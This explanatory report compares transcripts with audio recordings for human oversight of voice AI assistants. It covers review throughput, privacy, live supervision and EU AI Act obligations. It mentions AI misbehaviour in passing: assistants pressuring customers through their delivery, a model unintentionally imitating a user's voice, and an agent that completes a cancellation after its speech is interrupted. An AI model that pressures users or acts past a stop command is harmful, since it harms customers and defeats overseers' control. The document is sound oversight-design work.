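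Transcripts are quicker to review than recordings. A ten-minute call at 150 words a minute contains 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read at ordinary speed. In the time it takes to listen to 60 calls, a team could read 100. If there are always more calls than the team can review, recordings would catch more harmful sessions per hour only if delivery caused more than 45% of them. If each call, heard or read, also takes five minutes to check against the contract, that threshold drops to 35%. Reviewers could play recordings faster, but this would distort the pace and silences they are supposed to judge.

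Nobody has published an estimate of the real share for any voice product. A company that reviews only transcripts would have trouble estimating it, because its reviewers would miss every harm of this kind and might conclude there were none.

### Ways to organise the review

A company can combine the two methods. The next table applies the original catch rates to 100 harmful calls, 80 of them harmful through content and 20 through delivery:

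| Method | Content harms caught (of 80) | Delivery harms caught (of 20) | Minutes per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 48 | 0 | 6 |
| Recording only | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| Transcript first, then recording | 48 | 12 | 16 |
| Separate reviewers for transcript and recording | 48 to 64 | 12 | 16 |
| Words re-voiced neutrally | 40 to 48 | 0 | 10 |
| All transcripts, plus recordings of a random tenth | 48 to 50 | 1 | 7 |

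Reading first and listening second works this well only if hearing the recording doesn't change reviewers' minds about what they found in the transcript. The company could have them submit their verdict on the content before the audio becomes available, and then ask only about delivery. To save time, reviewers could listen only when something in the transcript gives them a reason to, but they would miss the harms that look most innocent in writing, such as a reply that reads "Of course. Sleep well."

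With separate reviewers, the result depends on whether they miss the same things. If the listener catches only content harms that the reader has already caught, the total stays at 48. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 80% of the content harms, or 64. Using two reviewers also raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls and their mistakes are independent, together they flag almost 10%. In 10,000 calls with 200 harmful ones, that is about 960 false alarms instead of 490.

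The little evidence on combining media comes from a much narrower task. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes people checking for mispronunciations in 208 spoken lines from AI-generated product advertisements. They marked 43 lines as defective from the audio alone, and 54 after also seeing the script and an AI judge's output. The script may have helped them notice real errors, or the AI's output may have influenced them. An automated recheck did worse with the audio, finding 38 of the 54 defects, compared with 44 without it. Reviewers should probably make their own decision before seeing an AI's judgment, and a company shouldn't assume that adding a medium always helps.

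Re-voicing means having a plain synthetic voice read out the AI's words. It removes the original delivery, so it cannot reveal harm caused by that delivery, and listening takes longer than reading a transcript. It may be most useful in experiments where one group hears the original and another hears the re-voiced version, because the difference in their reactions comes from the delivery. However, no voice is perfectly neutral, and a flat one may make a true answer sound doubtful.

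Random sampling is easy to set up and can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but it needs many recordings when harm is rare. If 2% of calls are harmful, and a fifth of those are harmful because of delivery, then delivery causes harm in only four calls in a thousand. Listeners who catch 60% of those calls would need to hear about 1,250 recordings, or more than 200 hours of audio, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

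The telephone company would probably do best to have reviewers read transcripts by default and have different people listen to a smaller set of recordings. Some of those recordings should be chosen at random. The rest could be calls where pressure is more likely, such as those where a customer asked to leave and then stayed, or where the timestamps show a long silence after a question.

### Accessibility, privacy and live supervision

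A strict rule for or against transcripts would exclude some reviewers. A deaf reviewer may be unable to judge tone of voice but can read a transcript that marks pauses and stress. A blind reviewer may use a screen reader, which reads text aloud, and so will hear even a transcript. If listeners miss errors because they can't easily go back, this reviewer needs an easy way to replay sentences.

The rule could also be unfair to some customers. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents, so overseers would read a less accurate record of what those callers said. When a complaint depends on what such a caller said, that should count as a reason to open the recording.

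Privacy is the best practical argument for transcripts. A company can remove names and account numbers from text, but a recording may identify the caller by voice and reveal an accent, an illness or a child in the next room. OpenAI considered identifying speakers by voice a privacy and surveillance risk and trained GPT‑4o to refuse such requests. After this training, the model correctly refused 98% of the time, up from 83%.

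A company that records the two sides of a call separately can avoid part of the problem by having its reviewers listen to the assistant but only read the customer's words. They would hear the assistant's tone, but they might not realise that the customer was upset.

Supervising calls as they happen is harder. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can keep up with fewer than two conversations at ordinary speaking speed, or at most about three by reading only the assistant's half. A listener can follow only one. On a busy service, software has to monitor most calls and alert a person when something seems wrong.

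Some faults also need an immediate response. In rare cases during testing, GPT‑4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice while answering. A transcript would not show this, and a reviewer who heard the recording the next day would be too late to stop it. OpenAI's filter for unapproved voices therefore had to work while the model was speaking.

However, Negi and colleagues point out that interrupting the system's speech does not necessarily stop an action it has already begun. A supervisor might silence the telephone assistant mid-sentence and find that it has cancelled the contract anyway. A stop button for a voice agent needs to halt both the speech and the action.

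### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates disclosure, logs and human oversight, but it doesn't specify whether overseers should read or listen. The disclosure rules already apply, while *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were late. The earliest of these duties had been due in August 2026.

| Duty | Applies to | From |
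|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Interactive AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated sound, pictures and text | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Logs and human oversight | High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs and human oversight | High-risk AI connected with products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

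The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that deepfake images, audio and video must now carry labels. The European Commission's guidelines on these rules (2026) list voice assistants, AI companions and avatars among the systems that must identify themselves. On the telephone, they must do so with an explicit spoken statement at the start, because a distinctive tone alone is not enough.

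According to the guidelines, one notice that people are dealing with an AI is usually enough. But reminders are likely to be needed where people are at greater risk of being misled, as in complaints handling or financial advice, or of becoming attached to an AI companion. An AI must also say that it is an AI when somebody asks. Developers can skip the notice only if it is obvious that the system is an AI, or if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A human-sounding voice makes it harder to argue that this is obvious.

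This duty falls on the system's provider. A telephone company that modifies another firm's generative AI and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. The rules can also cover companies outside the Union that offer their systems there.

A transcript can confirm that the assistant said, "This is an AI-powered assistant", but it cannot show whether the assistant rushed the sentence or music drowned it out. Since the Act requires the information to be clear, a company should listen to at least some of these notices.

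Companies that use emotion recognition on callers' voices must also tell the callers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that giving notice does not make the use lawful, because other parts of the Act may still prohibit it. Emotion recognition is also among the biometric systems listed in Annex III, so software that labels customers as angry or distressed could be high-risk. Software that analyses only the assistant's synthetic voice would presumably fall outside these rules, because that voice doesn't express a real person's emotions.

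An assistant that interviews job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that answers questions about telephone contracts probably is not. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them during use, disregard their output and stop them safely. So reviewing transcripts the following week would not be enough on its own.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign competent overseers and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Both minimums cover only logs that the organisation or provider controls.

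These logs do not have to contain the conversation. The record-keeping rule, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires systems to record "events" that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it does not mention transcripts or audio. A European standard on logging and human oversight might be more specific, but it was still under development when Spain's AI supervisor published its guidance in December (AESIA, 2025). EU privacy law still applies to whatever a company keeps.

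Overseers of high-risk systems must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and giving too little attention to design and context as causes of this bias. Design includes the choice between giving an overseer a page of text and a reassuring voice, and the company that uses the system will often make that choice.
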